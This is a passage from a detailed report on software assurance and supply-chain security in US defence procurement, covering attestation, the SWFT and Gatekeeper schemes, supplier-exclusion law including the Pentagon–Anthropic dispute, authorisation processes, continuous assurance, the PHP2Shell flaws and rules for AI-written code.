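If fear of prosecution reduced the share of careless signers to 30 per cent, the score would rise to 0.52. These percentages are invented, but they show why an attestation that nobody checks is weak evidence.

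### Why the White House withdrew the form

OMB withdrew both memoranda on 23 January 2026. Their replacement, M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), calls the old process "unproven and burdensome". OMB says the process put compliance ahead of real investment in security and kept agencies from writing requirements to suit their own needs, and that the old policy neglected insecure hardware.

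The new memorandum has no figures for the burden or for the form's effect on security. The point about hardware is correct, but OMB could have dealt with it by adding rules for hardware.

SAFECode, an industry group that promotes secure development, had its own doubts about the form, mainly because it covered only some of the practices in NIST's framework. But it did not find the form especially burdensome. A company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already, and it only had to say so, without writing a document to prove it. One attestation was also valid for the whole government. SAFECode expects that if each agency now writes its own version, suppliers will spend time on paperwork instead of on security, and agencies will use up the time of scarce experts. It urges agencies to keep relying on the framework.

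SAFECode's argument is persuasive for large suppliers, which sell to many agencies and would otherwise have to answer many different questionnaires. It is less persuasive for a start-up that has to build a security programme before anyone there can honestly sign the form. The critics of the withdrawal have no figures either. If mature companies met the requirements anyway, the form's main benefit would have been improving less mature ones, and SAFECode does not say how often that happened. *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that the attestation had created some uncertainty for contractors.

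Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, and adopt assurance policies that match their risks. M-26-05 also lets them:

- keep using the common form;
- require a current SBOM on request, which for a cloud service should describe the system as it actually runs;
- draw on NIST's framework and on CISA's guides to inventories of software and hardware components.

According to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), the rescission in practice replaces uniform requirements with a separate approach at each agency.

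In June 2025 the Department of Defense's *DoD Commercial-Off-the-Shelf (COTS) Information and Communications Technology Supply Chain Risk Management* (2025) told defence organisations to protect software integrity "in accordance with" M-22-18, which no longer applies. In the same document, the department had already described self-attestation as only one component and promised more robust methods, including independent assessments.

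### Software Fast Track and its 420 replies

The Department's main plan for those methods was Software Fast Track, or SWFT. Katie Arrington, then performing the duties of chief information officer, signed the founding memo on 24 April 2025. According to the Department of Defense's *Software Fast Track Initiative*, her office had 90 days to write a framework for security requirements, verification, information sharing and government-led decisions about risk. The Department also asked industry three sets of questions, about tools, outside assessment, and automation and AI.

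In outline, a supplier would submit a package of evidence, an outside assessor would review it, the Department would approve the software, and monitoring would continue afterwards. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans to Release Final SWFT Framework in July* reported that vendors would have to submit SBOMs for their test and production environments, plus one from a third party. This is sensible because comparing the supplier's SBOMs with the third party's could reveal components the supplier left out.

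The Department of War's *SWFT RFI Combined Summary* analyses 420 replies. Three-quarters of them cited NIST's framework, but many companies did not know how to prove that they followed it. They asked what evidence an attestation needs, how often they must renew it, and whether an outsider has to confirm it. The framework does not prescribe exact controls, so two companies can both claim to comply and mean different things. Some had trouble vouching for components because their own suppliers gave them incomplete information. Others warned that the cost might make small businesses stop selling software to the Department.

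Ninety per cent of the companies said they would provide an SBOM. Only 68 per cent of that group, or about 61 per cent of all the companies, clearly meant an SBOM for their own software. Another 22 per cent of the group offered to make SBOMs for other people's products, and the rest gave ambiguous answers. The Department blames the wording of its question for the confusion.

Of the companies, 53 per cent had both internal and external audits, 14 per cent had only external audits and 33 per cent had only internal ones. The most common scheme, at 42 per cent, was FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services. Many of the other audits companies mentioned, such as those for the ISO 27001 standard, examine how an organisation manages security, so a company can pass one and still ship flawed software.

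Ninety-six per cent of the companies would share documents from their risk assessments. The Department sorted these documents by type. Ninety-eight per cent of the companies offered something like a scan result or a test report, but only 22 per cent offered a plan of action and milestones, which lists known problems and when the supplier will fix them. An authorising official would probably find that list more useful than another clean scan result. Some companies may have included such a list under another name, since the replies used many different titles for the same documents.

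The replies indicate what interested companies would accept, but they are not evidence that any of these methods work. The companies chose to respond, and some seem to have been advertising, since they offered to make SBOMs for other people's products. The Department used generative AI to help write the summary, and warns that some of the consensus opinions may be wrong for its purposes.

### What was in operation in 2026

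The Department had planned to draft the SWFT framework by the end of July 2025. As of early December 2026, it appears not to have published a final framework or a list of approved SWFT assessors. Difficulty finding assessors may be part of the reason. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization* describes a logistical bottleneck, because outside auditors need technical capacity and security clearances to evaluate classified software.

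CMMC, the separate scheme for contractors' own networks, shows the risk of moving too fast. The Department halted its next phase, and Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests this was partly because businesses struggled to meet the existing standards. In September 2026, officials were still reviewing industry's comments on how to reform it (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*).

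Some of SWFT's ideas took effect that month through the evidence requirements of Instruction 8430.01, although the instruction does not list SWFT among its acronyms. The Department of War uses its own testers for independent checks. Even with automated evidence, development teams must plan periodic government cyber tests to confirm the findings and look for ways to attack.

Outside assessment was already routine for some commercial products. Software that a vendor runs as a cloud subscription needs a FedRAMP authorisation, for which the vendor normally hires an accredited assessor. Independent laboratories also test products such as firewalls under the international Common Criteria scheme. The laboratory compares the product with a protection profile, a set of security requirements for that type of product, but its approval is of little use if the product is then installed in a different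 configuration. The Department's June 2025 memo tells buyers of these products to apply the profile when they install them and to deal with any vulnerabilities the laboratory found.

An assessor paid by the supplier has a reason to be lenient, and even an independent assessor may not examine the evidence. The independent adviser for the Nimrod aircraft signed off its safety case without reading the main reports. Programme staff who receive an outside assessment should ask who paid for it, which version of the software the assessor examined, and whether the assessor compared the SBOM with the compiled program or only checked the SBOM's format.

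### The Army's Project Gatekeeper

A buyer can examine a supplier's code directly instead of depending on an assessor. The Army announced such a scheme in October 2026 and planned to start it on the 23rd. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* that companies will submit their code to an isolated environment, where AI will scan it for problems. The Army aims to assess and accredit the code in minutes instead of months.

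Project Gatekeeper will let vendors submit code before they have a contract, partly because some Army organisations would not talk to a vendor whose software lacked an authorisation to operate, and a newcomer could hardly get one without a customer. Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, also argues that the scheme is better than the alternative, because the Army had not always known how vendors' code was reaching it. Officials insist that they are not lowering the security requirements. They expected to add a government sign-on service by mid-November to make the scheme accessible to commercial firms.

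The isolation is a clear improvement, since malicious code can do less harm in a separate environment than on an Army network. The scan's value depends on how many flaws it misses, and the officials gave no figure for that. The small overlap between the three models' findings in Echo's test is a reason not to put much confidence in a clean result from one model. The code alone may also not show what the program is for, so the Army would need to give the model the program's requirements as well.

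Quick feedback could also help an attacker. A hostile vendor could submit a back door, see whether the scanner flags it, disguise it better and try again until the program passes. Honest vendors need the same feedback to fix their mistakes, so the Army can't simply withhold it. It could keep every submission, have a person look at vendors whose code changes suspiciously, and run a second scan whose results the vendor never sees. Before installation, it should also compare hashes to confirm that the vendor delivered the program that passed.

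### The legal power to exclude a supplier

Governments worry about some suppliers even though nobody has found anything wrong with their products. For example, a foreign state might force a company to add a back door to its next update, and no inspection of the current version could rule that out.

Congress has restricted some companies by name. The June 2025 memo tells defence buyers to use contract clauses that exclude certain telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from five Chinese companies (Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua) and products from the Russian security company Kaspersky. A named ban is easy to apply and does not require the programme to prove anything about the supplier, but it cannot cover a company that Congress has not considered.

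Two other laws let officials act case by case:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The defence secretary and the heads of the military departments | The head of any executive agency |
| What it protects | National security systems | A wider range of information technology |
| Who might do the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Warning to the supplier | The law does not require one in advance | Notice and 30 days to reply, unless the matter is urgent |

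Under both laws, the risk is that somebody may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise interfere with it to spy on or disrupt a system. Senior purchasing and information officials must first recommend the exclusion based on a risk assessment. The decision-maker must then find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Officials do not have to prove that sabotage has happened or that the current product contains a flaw.

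The Department keeps a list of suppliers restricted under section 3252, and the June 2025 memo tells buyers for national security systems to check proposed products against it. The memo also lists 12 kinds of supplier risk, including foreign ownership, bankruptcy and bad weather. Most of these risks are reasons to arrange a second source or a spare copy of the code, but would not justify an exclusion under either law.

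### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon used both laws against Anthropic, an American AI company. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). They then disagreed about how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

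When negotiations failed, the Pentagon sent Anthropic two letters designating it a supply-chain risk, one under section 3252 and one under section 4713. Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to bring two cases because a district court in California could hear the challenge under section 3252, but the challenge under section 4713 had to go to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) says it received the formal section 4713 determination on 19 March, more than two weeks after the date on the document.

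In the California case, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked Anthropic's section 3252 designation on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that it was unlawful and violated the company's constitutional rights. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics. She also noted that the Pentagon had continued to pursue work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage. Semafor reported that her March order left the Pentagon free to use other suppliers.

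On 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. In reasoning quoted by MeriTalk, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains vital AI during an active conflict. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the defence secretary had a duty to try less intrusive measures first, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). He said that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it.

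The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider continued integration of Claude into its systems a national-security risk covered by the law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the court found "ample support" for the label. The ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Anthropic said that it disagreed and was considering further review. Axios had expected the government to appeal the California ruling.

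The two decisions can both stand because they concern different laws and different designations. The Pentagon and Anthropic have an underlying disagreement about what counts as a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon considers a supplier that reserves the right to refuse lawful military uses a risk to systems that depend on it. Anthropic argues that the government turned a contract dispute into a punishment, and that any contractor whose views officials dislike could be treated the same way. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticises the ruling, arguing that it widens the definition and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

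The case shows that a programme manager may learn very little about the quality of software from an exclusion, but may still have to find and replace the product quickly. An SBOM helps with the search, but it might not list an AI model that a contractor used only to write or test the code. Before building a product into a system, a programme can reduce the risk of a similar dispute by agreeing which uses the supplier allows and who can change or withdraw the product later.

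### Product rules in the European Union and Britain

American policy works mostly through government purchasing, whereas the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, applies to almost anyone who sells software or connected devices in the EU, whoever the customer is. Manufacturers must assess a product's risks, sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, keep an SBOM and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. They can assess most products themselves, but some higher-risk types need an outside assessment. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As adopted, the act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from September 2026 and to meet most of the other duties from December 2027.

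Britain chose a lighter, voluntary approach for software in general. Its Software Security Code of Practice, published in May 2025, has 14 principles covering design, the build environment, maintenance and communication with customers. A British buyer who wants to rely on the code has to ask for it in the contract, much as an American agency now does with the common form.

The EU act exempts products made exclusively for defence, so it would not apply to the drone's navigation unit. It would apply to a commercial router in the ground station if the manufacturer also sold that router in Europe. An American programme could then ask the manufacturer for the SBOM and risk assessment that the act requires, although the act would not oblige the manufacturer to share them.

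## Getting authorisation and keeping the case valid as software changes

A US military system needs an authority to operate (ATO) before it can go into service. The authorising official grants it at the end of a process called the Risk Management Framework, which NIST wrote for federal agencies and the Department of Defense adopted in 2014. For the drone, the seven steps would be:

1. Prepare: decide who is responsible, which missions matter and where the system's boundary lies.
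2. Categorise: rate the harm from losing the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its information.
3. Select: choose controls, which are safeguards such as login rules and activity logs, from a standard catalogue.
4. Implement: put the controls in place and describe them in a security plan.
5. Assess: have an assessor check whether each control works.
6. Authorise: have the official accept the remaining risk or refuse it.
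7. Monitor: watch for new threats, failed controls and changes to the system.

The official mainly reads the security plan, the assessor's report, and the plan of action and milestones for known problems. An executive summary usually comes first, and a busy official may read little else. The official can grant the authorisation, with or without conditions, or refuse it. Small components such as the gateway normally don't get their own authorisation. An assessor checks them, and the programme includes them in the drone's package.

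### Where an assurance case fits in the package

The authorisation package covers controls one at a time, so it is easy to miss a fault in how they work together. For example, NIST's catalogue includes a control that stops a system from installing software without a valid signature. An assessor might try an unsigned file, see the gateway reject it and mark the control as satisfied. But that test would not reveal that the gateway reads each file twice. To support the side-claim in an assurance case, somebody would have had to look for that fault.

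The framework doesn't require a structured argument. NIST's guide to assessing controls uses the term "assurance case" mainly to mean collecting evidence that the controls work and presenting it usefully. The Department of War's 2026 instruction on software requires evidence as an input to risk management, but doesn't require an argument that connects the evidence to a claim. A programme that wants a case therefore has to request one in the contract.

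It can then use the case without creating a second set of paperwork. The top-level claim and the most serious open doubts can go in the executive summary, and each subclaim can refer to the controls that support it. Doubts that the supplier still has to resolve belong in the plan of action and milestones, each with a deadline and the name of the person responsible.

### Approving a system that soon no longer exists

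An ordinary authorisation has typically lasted up to three years. If the drone's supplier releases new software every two weeks, it will ship about 78 updates before a three-year authorisation expires, and the assessor will have examined only the version that existed at the start.

This is partly a criticism of how people use the framework. Monitoring was always one of its steps, and a significant change is supposed to trigger a new look at the risk. But a programme that has spent a year getting its approval has little reason to reopen it. Shery Thomas, an official at Navy Installations Command, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for 'Machine-Speed' Defense* that the biggest hurdle was getting people to stop thinking in terms of "a three-year approval process".

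The alternative is continuous authorisation. Aquia's *An Overview of the Department of War's New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*, a consultancy's blog post, contrasts a static approval for a set period with one that lets an organisation keep assessing and deploying parts of a system within its risk tolerance. In effect, the official approves the way a team builds, tests and monitors software, and limits what it may release without further approval. For the drone, the team could release a change to the map's colours immediately, but would have to take a change to the gateway or a new network connection back to the official. These limits need careful drafting, because a team under pressure will be tempted to classify its changes as minor.

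### The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct

On 24 September 2025 the Department of War announced a replacement for the framework, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. It blamed the old framework for relying too much on static checklists and manual work, and promised to move from "snapshot in time" assessments to continuous ones. The construct has five phases, which the DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, an official chart, matches to the old steps:

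| Phase | Main work | Old steps |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Form a team and choose the security and survivability requirements | Prepare, categorise, select |
| Build | Implement them and start sending data to the monitoring system | Implement |
| Test | Evaluate the system and fix what the testers find, with penetration tests for high-risk systems | Assess |
| Onboard | Review the risk, check the critical controls and accept the system for continuous monitoring | Authorise |
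| Operations | Watch dashboards and alerts, and disconnect the system if the risk is too high | Monitor |

Ten principles, or "tenets", apply throughout:

- Automation: let software do repetitive work.
- Critical controls: identify and track the safeguards that matter most.
- Continuous monitoring and ATO: keep the authorisation up to date with current data.
- DevSecOps: make security part of developing, testing and deploying software.
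- Cyber survivability: keep working under attack.
- Training: prepare staff for their roles.
- Enterprise services and inheritance: use safeguards that a shared service already provides.
- Operationalisation: give the people responsible a nearly live view of the risk.
- Reciprocity: reuse other organisations' assessments.
- Cybersecurity assessments: base tests on real threats.

Every old step remains in the table, which gives the critics some support. Georgianna Shea of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, said in Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* that the replacement looked like current processes rearranged under a new name. She wanted penetration testing to start in the design phase and the build phase to include measurable survivability targets.

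Shea also worried about the watch officers who can disconnect a system during the operations phase. In the drone example, an officer might see odd traffic from the ground station and disconnect the station while a strike aircraft is waiting for a ship's position. The programme should agree beforehand whom the officer must consult and what the crew should do if nobody can be reached.

Others doubted that checklists would go away. In AFCEA's *Defense Industry Welcomes Initial CSRMC Policy*, Michael Smith of the security company DigiCert said that leaders always announce the end of checklists, and that a process based on controls, each with its own test and paperwork, tends to bring them back. Magdalena LoGrande, an engineer at the contractor Sigma Defense, said that the old framework was already moving towards continuous monitoring. In her view, it lacked enforcement and support from leaders,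 and a new name would not provide either.

### How much had changed by late 2026

The first release was a two-page policy outline and a graphic. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, a government shutdown then delayed the implementation plan and the funding. SealingTech's *What's next for the DoW's New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct?* (February 2026), a vendor's summary, still placed the final guidance and the first transfers of older programmes "in the coming months".

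Official documents since then are not much clearer. The Department's new chief information officer told Congress in March that her office was conducting a "bottom-up review" of risk management and refining the authorisation process. Her written statement, *Transforming the Department of War's Technology Ecosystem and Cybersecurity Program* (Davies, 2026), does not name the construct. The procedures in the software instruction she approved in August do not name it either, although they promote continuous authorisation and shared evidence. They still require an ATO for software that a vendor runs as a cloud subscription.

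So the Department seems to have adopted some of the construct's ideas without completing the change. Systems approved under the old framework still depend on those approvals, and Chris Usserman of the security company Infoblox told AFCEA that extending the new requirements to them would "come down to dollars". The armed services have also made their own changes. The U.S. Army's *Risk Management Framework Modernization* (2025), a memo that predates the construct, reduced multiple control assessments to one and dropped the Army-wide deadline for systems to enter continuous monitoring. A programme manager should get the authorising official's written agreement on which process applies before paying for any evidence.

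### Accepting another office's evidence

Reciprocity means that one authorising official accepts evidence another office has already produced. Without it, ten offices that use the same map program might pay for ten similar assessments. The Department of War's instruction directs officials to accept standard machine-readable evidence from its software platforms. The evidence must identify the protections in place and the remaining risks, including known weaknesses.

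Reusing an approval can be dangerous when the second office uses the software differently. Suppose an army unit runs ChartView 1.2, which contains the QuickUnpack flaw that lets a malformed map run an attacker's code. The unit loads maps only from checked discs, so its authorising official reasonably accepts the risk. A navy ship then adopts the program, relying on the army's approval, but downloads its maps over a network. The army's evidence is still accurate, but an attacker can reach the flaw on the ship through the network.

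| Evidence from the first office | When the second office can use it |
|---|---|
| SBOM and build provenance | The installed program has the same hash |
| Static analysis | The version and build settings are the same |
| Penetration test | The configuration and the attacker's likely access are similar |
| "No attacker can reach this flaw" | The system has the same connections |
| "Staff load only checked maps" | The new staff follow the same rule |

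The lower rows depend more on people and surroundings, so they need more checking. Smith makes a similar point to AFCEA: an office need not reassess the shared component, but it still has to examine its own dependencies on that component and the remaining risk.

Reuse also spreads mistakes, because every office that relies on an assessment also misses any flaw the first assessor overlooked. For a widely used critical component, it may be worth paying for a second independent assessment and sharing both.

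### Keeping the links between evidence and claims

An assurance case goes out of date in the same way as an authorisation. To keep it valid, the supplier first needs to record the program hash, components, settings and assumptions that each piece of evidence depends on. After a change, the engineers find all the evidence that depends on what changed and trace it to the claims it supports. They then repeat only the checks whose results no longer apply.

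Here is an invented example. The gateway uses a library called SignCheck to verify signatures. Version 4.1 has a flaw that lets a malformed file crash the gateway, so the supplier moves to version 4.2. The case contains six items of evidence:

| Evidence | What it depends on | Status after the update | Work needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring inspection | Circuit board | Valid | None |
| Proof that the check accepts only valid signatures | SignCheck's source code | Invalid | Three weeks |
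| Test with 50,000 forged files | Compiled program | Invalid | Two hours |
| Test that swaps files after the check | Compiled program | Invalid | One hour |
| Review of how the gateway copies files | Gateway code, and how SignCheck receives a file | Uncertain | Half a day |
| Audit of how the manufacturer stores its key | Manufacturer's procedures | Valid | None |

The update invalidates one proof and two test results. The code review may still be valid because nobody changed the gateway's own code, but it depends on SignCheck checking the copy in the gateway's memory. If version 4.2 opened the original file on the display instead, the gateway would again be checking one file and installing another. A tool that only looked for changes in the gateway's code would miss this, so an engineer reads the new library's interface. SignCheck still uses the copy, so the review remains valid.

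By the end of the next day, the supplier has repeated both tests and only has to redo the proof. The programme could install the new version immediately and rely on tests for three weeks. It could also keep the old version and lock the maintenance port, loading no software through it until the proof is ready. The second option is safer if the drone can wait for updates, because an attacker can't exploit the flaw through a locked, unused port. If the navigation unit needs an urgent repair, the authorising official may prefer to install the new version. Either way, the assurance case should show that the proof is missing and when it is due.

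Selective checking depends on the links being complete, and engineers will forget some. The supplier could repeat every practical check once a year, say, including those recorded as unaffected. If one of those gives a different result, a link is probably missing.

Some claims can become false without any change to the software. If the crew chief finds a broken seal on the navigation unit, the gateway argument no longer applies to that aircraft, though it still applies to the rest of the fleet. Other assumptions can be monitored automatically. For example, a log entry showing that the navigation unit received software while the gateway was switched off would contradict the claim that software can reach the unit only through the gateway.

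### Research on automating the work

Software can do much of this record-keeping. In 2019 DARPA announced Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS), a research programme to automate the evaluation of assurance evidence so that certifiers can decide sooner whether a system's risk is acceptable. One product of the programme, GE Research's Rapid Assurance Curation Kit, is a database that puts requirements, code, tests and results from different tools into a common structure. An engineer can then search for requirements without tests, or for results from an old version.

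ARCOS also paid for the logic program that Murugesan and colleagues demonstrated on the ArduCopter autopilot, and for the CLARISSA software for Assurance 2.0. These projects showed that tools can organise evidence and find some gaps in an argument. Such demonstrations do not establish how much time the tools would save a certifier on a real weapon, or whether the certifier would miss fewer faults.

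A framework from November 2025 covers the whole cycle of change. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, cite earlier research which found that people maintain safety cases largely by hand, at high cost and with many errors, and that their estimates of what a change affects are too pessimistic. The framework has three parts:

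- During design, engineers verify a model of the system and attach labels to the goals in a GSN argument. The labels record such things as which assumptions need monitoring and how much it would cost to replace the evidence.
- In operation, monitors reopen a goal if an assumption fails or if a calculated confidence score falls below a threshold, such as 0.95.
- After a change, the engineers classify the goals as valid, invalid or uncertain. They rank the last two groups by cost and importance to safety, then repeat cheap checks automatically and leave difficult ones to people.

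The case study is a wheeled robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. It slows down above one radiation threshold and stops above a higher one. In both modes it ignores its operator's commands, in case they are unsafe. One model checker explored a model with 209 states and confirmed that the safety controller always behaves predictably and can never get stuck. A second tool, PRISM, calculated probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone.

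Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote a plug-in that reruns PRISM whenever an engineer saves the list of properties to verify, then rebuilds the GSN argument from the results. This prevents copying errors and stale results. But because saving the list is the trigger they describe, an engineer who changed only the model might have to save the list again to get a new argument.

The generated argument is also shallow, with one goal for each property beneath a goal that all of them hold. People still have to argue that these are the right properties and that the model matches the robot. They also insert the labels and link results from the first model checker by hand. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design part so far, and the robot is an illustrative scenario, so the monitoring and the response to changes remain untested.

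Certification in small steps is at a similar stage. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, describes a "lifecycle paradox" in which armed forces buy hardware over decades but its software has to change within days or hours. The paper recommends demonstrating incremental certification between 2027 and 2029.

### How quickly "no known vulnerabilities" expired in October 2026

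On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. They affected versions from 5.4.0, which came out in 2012, to 8.5.11.

Suppose the drone's ground station had a maintenance website written in PHP. A dependency scan in early October would have correctly reported no known vulnerabilities, but that result would have been out of date by 21 October.

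Attackers were trying to exploit the flaws before they were announced. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes Amazon's finding of an attempt on 17 October. OffSeq, a security company that runs decoy servers, received its first suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix (*PHP2Shell in the wild*, 2026). So for several days, some attackers knew about flaws that a buyer's scan would not have detected.

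Checking whether a server had the repair was also awkward. *PHP2Shell*, a guide for administrators (sonic0002, 2026), warns that a fully patched Ubuntu 24.04 server still reports PHP version 8.3.6, although the PHP project's own fix for that series is 8.3.36. Ubuntu's maintainers add repairs to an older version without changing its main number, so a scanner that compared only those numbers would raise a false alarm. Even when the new files are on disk, a program that started before the update can keep running the old code.

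Many organisations took their websites offline until they could install the fixes. In late October SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported real attacks but no mass exploitation. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted to PHP2Shell and other flaws that AI had discovered that month. The lack of mass attacks doesn't show that it did, because the shutdowns and rapid repairs may have helped to prevent them. Going offline harms a military user more than most website owners if a mission depends on the system.

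A programme can prepare by repeating its scans at least daily, but its case should not rely too heavily on "no known vulnerabilities". PHP2Shell gave attackers only the permissions of the PHP program. If the ground station's design prevented that program from reaching the flight controls, the evidence for this separation would have been as strong on 21 October as the day before, and the official could have switched off the maintenance website and kept the drones flying.

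### What automated evidence leaves to people

Automation works best for checks that somebody has already defined. After every release, a computer can check whether the hashes match, whether the SBOM lists a component with a newly reported flaw, whether a setting has changed and whether existing tests still pass. It does this faster and more reliably than people would. But automated checks won't reveal that the gateway reads files twice unless somebody has written a test for it.

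The Department of War's instruction retains periodic independent government tests alongside the automated evidence. The hardest part of this testing to automate is finding ways to attack the system, because testers may combine a weak password, a forgotten connection and a technician's habit in a way that no requirement mentions.

An attacker can also target the servers that build and test the software, as at SolarWinds. The instruction therefore directs the Department's organisations to treat these servers as critical infrastructure, with their own authorisation and monitoring. Adversarial testing must also cover the servers, the scripts and the source code repositories, and teams must track every finding until they have fixed it.

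Independent tests take too long to run before every fortnightly release, and the instruction does not set an interval for them. A programme could release routine updates on automated evidence and schedule independent tests once a year. It should bring the testers in sooner if a release changes a Level I component, adds a connection or weakens an assumption in the case. The new version of SignCheck would need an early test because the gateway is a Level I component, even though the supplier changed only one library.

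## Assuring systems that contain AI or were written with it

AI can enter the drone programme in two ways. An engineer might have a coding model write part of the gateway's software. This produces ordinary code, and every claim in the gateway's assurance case still applies to it. Or the supplier might install a trained model on the drone to identify warships in the camera's view. No line of code in that model contains the rule for recognising a warship, so a reviewer has much less to examine.

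### The Pentagon's rules for AI-written code

Section 3.6 of the Department of War's 2026 instruction on software treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. All AI-generated code, including scripts and automated tests, must go through the same or similar review and security testing as handwritten code. The review must check for vulnerabilities, safety problems, logical errors, subtle bugs and licence problems before the code is merged with the rest of the software.

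It is sensible to include tests in this rule. Suppose a model writes both the gateway's code and its tests, and nobody has told it that the maintenance display might swap files. It may write code that reads each file twice and tests that never try a swap. The code then passes those tests because the same omission affected both.

Staff may not enter non-public code or design documents into a generative AI service unless the service is approved and runs on the Department's own systems. Vendors of approved tools must guarantee by contract that nobody will use government data or prompts to train outside models.

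Each software project must also record the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software" and include this record in its evidence package. If engineers later learn that one version of a coding model tends to leave out a certain check, they can find out whether the project used that version. They can find the affected code only if the record also links each change to a model. The instruction does not require that link, but a contract could require it in the version history.

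Developers remain fully accountable for code they generate with AI. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, takes this as a hint that staff could be held responsible if something goes wrong. Holding them responsible is reasonable only if they have time to read the code.

### Flaw rates and reviewers' time

In 2025 Veracode, a security company that sells code-scanning tools, gave 80 programming tasks to more than 100 AI models. The models introduced a known type of flaw in 45 per cent of cases, and newer and larger models did no better than others. Veracode chose tasks that invite a particular flaw, so this rate does not apply to AI-written code in general.

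Songwen Zhao and colleagues published a harder test in December 2025. It used 200 feature requests from open-source projects that human programmers had originally implemented with vulnerable code. When a coding agent using Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet attempted them, 61 per cent of its solutions worked but only 10.5 per cent were secure, so about five in six of the working solutions were insecure. This does not show that AI writes less secure code than people, because the test included only tasks where people had written vulnerable code.

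Current models are much more capable than those of 2025, so these failure rates are little guide to how often current models fail. The gap between how often the code works and how often it is secure is more useful, because an acceptance test checks only whether the code works. A programme can measure this gap for its own tools by giving them tasks with a known trap, such as a display that swaps files.

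Whether human reviewers can keep pace depends partly on how much code they must read and how fast they can read it. A 2006 study of code review at Cisco, by the tool vendor SmartBear, suggested that reviewers miss more defects if they read faster than about 400 to 500 lines an hour. Suppose AI tools change 20,000 lines of the drone's software a day. At 400 lines an hour, reading everything would take 50 hours, or four hours each for more than a dozen people. If only 1,000 of those lines affect critical functions, one person can read them in two and a half hours.

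People can keep up with the changes that section 3.6 reserves for human review, provided that the critical code is small and separate. Keeping the gateway small therefore makes human review practical and the gateway easier to verify. The programme also needs an automatic rule for sorting changes, for example that any change to a Level I component or a library it uses goes to a person, because a team in a hurry will otherwise decide that very little is critical.

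AI reviewers can check the rest, preferably using a different model from the one that wrote the code. For critical changes, the risk is that human approval becomes a formality. Someone could approve 1,000 lines in five minutes and meet the wording of section 3.6 without having reviewed the code properly. To test for this, a programme could occasionally plant a harmless flaw in a critical change and count how often reviewers notice.

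### What is different about a trained model

To build the ship classifier, engineers collect thousands of labelled pictures. A training program then adjusts the model's weights, which are millions of numbers, until its answers match the labels. Building software this way weakens the usual assurance argument in several places.

Engineers train a warship classifier on examples because nobody can write a full specification of what a warship looks like from every angle and in every light. Without that specification, they could prove that the classifier never writes outside its memory, but not that it recognises warships. Code review is also limited, because reviewers can read the training program but learn almost nothing from the weights.

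The remaining evidence is testing, and the tests may not represent use. Suppose the classifier makes no mistakes on 3,000 pictures of civilian ships. If the pictures were independent, this would support a claim that it mistakes fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian ships for warships. But if they show only 60 ships, 50 times each, and the classifier tends to get all the pictures of a ship right or all of them wrong, the test is closer to 60 trials, which would only support a claim that the error rate is below about 5 per cent. The pictures may also all have been taken in summer, in which case they don't test the classifier in the conditions of other seasons.

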